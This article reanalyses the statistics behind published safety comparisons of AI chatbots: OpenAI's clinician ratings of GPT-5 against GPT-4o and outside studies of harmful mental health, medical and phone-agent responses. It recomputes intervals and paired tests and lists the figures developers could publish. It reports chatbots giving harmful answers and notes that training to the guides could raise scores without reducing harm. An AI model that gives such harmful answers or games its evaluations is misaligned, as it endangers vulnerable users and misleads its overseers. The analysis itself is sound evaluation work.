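| Needed for the calculation | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Each model's rate of undesired responses | Only the relative reduction |
| Number of responses from each model | One n per subject |
| Confidence intervals | None |
| Clinicians per response | Not stated; more than 170 helped with the research in some way |
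| Agreement for each model | One range for everything, without kappa |
| Whether both models answered the same prompts | Not stated |
| Whether clinicians knew which model they were reading | Not stated |

The three values of n total 1,814, and OpenAI says that the clinicians reviewed "more than 1,800" responses, so n probably counts the responses from all the models together. If GPT-5 and GPT-4o each produced half of the 677 responses, each had about 338. OpenAI also refers to "previous models" in the plural, so a third model may have produced some of the 677.

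### From 39% to percentage points

The table gives Newcombe's 95% interval for the difference between the two rates, in percentage points, at three possible rates of undesired responses from GPT-4o. The labels are assumed to be independent and the two groups equal in size.

| Subject | GPT-4o at 10% | GPT-4o at 30% | GPT-4o at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | −0.2 to 8.1 | 5.3 to 18.0 | 12.1 to 26.6 |
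| Self-harm and suicide | 1.1 to 9.4 | 9.2 to 21.9 | 18.6 to 33.0 |
| Emotional reliance | −0.6 to 9.1 | 5.2 to 19.8 | 12.5 to 29.0 |

All three improvements are significant if GPT-4o's rate was 30% or more, but only the improvement for self-harm is significant if it was 10%. A third model with an equal share of the 677 responses would widen the first interval in the middle column to between 3.8 and 19.4 points.

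The agreement figures help narrow down the actual rate. Agreement of 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range, means a kappa of about 0.48 if half of all labels were "undesired", 0.38 if 30% were, and roughly 0 (chance level) if 15% were. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair", which on Landis and Koch's scale means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. If OpenAI meant the word in that sense, either 21% to 32% of the labels were "undesired" or 68% to 79% were. For the first subject, this puts GPT-4o's rate at roughly 26% to 39%, or above 80%, and the interval excludes zero in both cases.

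So the improvement was probably larger than random sampling of responses would explain. But this conclusion depends on the wording of one adjective, which publishing a single percentage would have avoided.

The calculation also assumes that the labels are independent. With GPT-4o at 30%, the interval for the first subject would reach zero if the true variance were about 3.3 times what the formula gives. Related conversations could increase the variance that much. So could a small team of annotators, for example four clinicians, if the difference each found between the two models varied across the team with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

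Blinding matters more here than in a comparison with clear-cut labels, because clinicians who knew which model was new could have favoured it on the many doubtful responses. At 74% agreement, two clinicians would disagree about roughly 88 of 338 responses. If GPT-4o had 101 undesired responses and GPT-5 had 62, changing 17 of GPT-5's labels to undesired would make the difference non-significant.

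### How much do OpenAI's other results add?

OpenAI used an automated evaluation as well as clinicians. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the evaluation rated 92% of the updated model's responses as compliant with the company's guidelines, compared with 27% for the August version of GPT-5. Compliance rose from 77% to 91% for self-harm and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. With 1,000 independent responses per model, the confidence interval for the rise from 27% to 92% would be about plus or minus 3 points, so chance cannot explain these results.

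OpenAI also estimated that non-compliant responses fell in real use, by 65% for mental health, 65% for self-harm and about 80% for emotional reliance. This addresses a weakness of the other tests, which used conversations chosen because models handled them badly. All three kinds of evidence show an improvement, which would be unlikely if the result from the 677 responses were just luck.

However, these measurements are less independent than they look. The automated tests and the estimates from real use both apply OpenAI's guides to desired behaviour. Clinicians from the same network advised on the approach, wrote ideal responses and helped to produce evaluations. If the guides omit some kind of harm, all of these measurements could miss it, and training the model to follow the guides would raise its scores without reducing that harm.

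OpenAI acknowledges that its estimates from real use are also difficult because the messages being counted are rare. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of messages. A detector that caught every such message but also wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would flag about as many ordinary messages as real cases. The share of false cases could also change between the two periods.

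The baselines also differ, since the clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests and the estimates from real use compared it with the August version of GPT-5. A large improvement over the August version shows little about the improvement over GPT-4o unless we know how those two earlier models compared.

The addendum has some of the same gaps. Its automated scores for mental health and emotional reliance nearly match the ones above, but its two self-harm scores differ, rising from 87.4% to 93.3% for intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for instructions. It gives no sample sizes for these tests, and sample size matters most when a change is small. The score for extremism, for example, fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. With 300 responses per model, the interval for that 0.8-point fall would run from −3.3 to 4.9 points, and with 10,000 it would run from 0.1 to 1.5 points.

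The addendum gives a sample size for SimpleQA, a test with about 4,000 factual questions, so readers can check that result, although it measures accuracy rather than safety. The rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. If we treat the two runs as separate samples, the confidence interval for the increase is roughly 0.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

### Was GPT-5 already safer than GPT-4o?

Two outside tests compared the earlier version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o. In one, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent both models the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025) reported 63 harmful responses from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o. Futurism called the result an obvious downgrade.

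The difference is 9.2 points, but Newcombe's interval runs from −3.4 to 21.4. The difference would be significant in a paired analysis if the two models' labels differed on fewer than about 30 of the 120 prompts. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect about 60 such prompts. We cannot tell from the counts alone whether GPT-5 was worse.

The second test, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, was more careful. It used 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 similar statements without psychotic content. Clinicians rated the appropriateness of each response without knowing which chatbot version had produced it. The odds of a less appropriate response were 9.1 times as high on psychotic prompts as on ordinary ones for GPT-5 (95% interval 4.2 to 21.0) and 14.2 times as high for GPT-4o (6.1 to 37.2).

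*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a JAMA Network news release about the study, notes that the intervals for the two odds ratios overlap, but this overlap does not rule out a difference. Dividing one odds ratio by the other gives 0.64. If we recover the standard errors from the published intervals and treat the results as independent, the interval for that ratio is 0.19 to 2.1.

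This is compatible with both a large improvement and a substantial worsening. Amandeep Jutla, the study's corresponding author, told The Washington Times (2026) that the team had found no statistically meaningful difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. That is accurate, but it is not evidence that the two were equally safe. The team ran its test in August 2025, so its results cannot confirm or contradict OpenAI's claims about the October update.

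### Hidden names and published counts

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, the 2026 study of agents that operate phones, reports far more about its annotators. Two product specialists labelled outputs from eight models as safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful. They did not see the models' names, the automated scores or each other's labels. On 158 representative outputs, they agreed 86.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78 (interval 0.69 to 0.87). Both figures are from before a third expert settled disagreements. The interval comes from resampling whole cases, to allow for related outputs.

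When a comparison reports both agreement and kappa, readers can calculate the agreement expected by chance, which is about 37% here. They can't do this for OpenAI's 71% to 77% agreement because it was reported without kappa.

The specialists checked only a sample, though. A fixed rule scored the main results by comparing each action with a safe and an unsafe reference action. Agreement between two people does not show how well that rule matches their judgments. The study gives no confidence intervals for its main rates because it treats them as exact measurements on a fixed set of cases. The rates are exact for the outputs it recorded, but not for other risky moments on a phone.

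The study publishes its counts, so readers can calculate the confidence intervals it omits. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the unsafe action in 71 of 684 cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 54. The difference is 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval of −0.6 to 5.6.

The counts also show that the overall rate of unsafe actions is misleading. AutoGLM 9B, a weaker model, took the unsafe action in 65 cases, slightly fewer than Gemini, but it did nothing useful in 489. When the models took a relevant action, AutoGLM's was unsafe 33% of the time and Gemini's 14%.

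### When published figures reveal the pairing

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) compared four chatbots on 222 questions that patients might ask. Fifteen doctors labelled the responses without knowing which chatbot wrote them. Each question went to one doctor, who judged all four responses in random order. Differences in strictness between doctors therefore mostly cancel out when the chatbots are compared, but the study didn't measure how often doctors agreed about the same response.

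The doctors found problems in 48 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 70 from GPT-4o. Draelos and colleagues report that this difference is not significant (p = 0.11 after a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons), but their test treated the responses as independent samples even though both chatbots answered the same questions. They also report correlations of 0.26 to 0.38 between the chatbots' labels across questions, which is enough to estimate the result of a paired test. For correlations in that range, the corrected p-value would be between about 0.02 and 0.04, so Draelos and colleagues probably missed a difference that their data support.

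A more recent study used the pairing. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same 90 questions to three chatbots and had two psychiatrists judge the responses without knowing which chatbot wrote them. They chose their main outcome and analysis beforehand. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5 Instant, gave 71 acceptable responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 65 and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, gave 54.

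If Xiao and colleagues used the exact McNemar test, as both p-values suggest, readers can work out how many questions only one model in each pair answered acceptably. The p-value for ChatGPT against Gemini is 0.180, which Holm's correction leaves unchanged because it is the largest of the three. For a difference of six questions, the exact test gives 0.180 only if ChatGPT alone was acceptable on 10 and Gemini alone on 4. For Gemini against Doubao, the corrected p-value of 0.025 fits a split of 14 to 3. The paired intervals in the table are calculated from these splits.

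| Comparison (higher rate first) | Counts | Interval as separate samples | Paired interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate: GPT-5 and GPT-4o, harmful | 63 and 52 of 120 | −3.4 to 21.4 | Unknown |
| Draelos and colleagues: GPT-4o and Claude, problematic | 70 and 48 of 222 | 1.7 to 18.0 | 2.9 to 16.9 or narrower |
| Draelos and colleagues: GPT-4o and Claude, unsafe | 30 and 11 of 222 | 3.2 to 14.1 | Unknown |
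| Xiao and colleagues: Gemini and ChatGPT, not acceptable | 25 and 19 of 90 | −5.9 to 19.0 | −1.4 to 14.7 |
| Xiao and colleagues: Doubao and Gemini, not acceptable | 36 and 25 of 90 | −1.6 to 25.4 | 3.6 to 20.8 |

The difference in the last row is significant only in the paired analysis, so a reader who had the counts but not the p-values would have reached the wrong conclusion.

A paper that reports its raw counts can still make unreliable claims. Draelos and colleagues multiply Claude's 5% unsafe rate by 43 million questions a month to get more than 2 million unsafe responses. Wilson's interval for 11 out of 222 is 2.8% to 8.7%, so sampling error alone would put the total anywhere from 1.2 to 3.7 million. The questions were also a hand-picked set of requests for advice, not a random sample of what patients ask.

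### The figures to report

A developer can make a comparison checkable by publishing:

- the numbers of safe, unsafe and unclear responses for each model, or the full paired table if both models answered the same prompts;
- how the developer chose the prompts, how many separate scenarios they came from, and how many responses each model gave to each prompt;
- the number of annotators, the labels per response, and each annotator's counts for each model;
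- the table of agreements and disagreements for each model before adjudication, with the rule that produced the final labels;
- what the annotators knew about the source of the responses;
- the exact model versions, settings and test dates.

A file with one row per label, giving codes for the prompt, model and annotator, would supply most of the numbers needed to check a comparison. The data set for *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2025) takes this form, with 1,592 rows in about 106 kilobytes. It contains none of the prompts or responses, so a developer could publish a similar file without revealing what anyone wrote to the chatbot.
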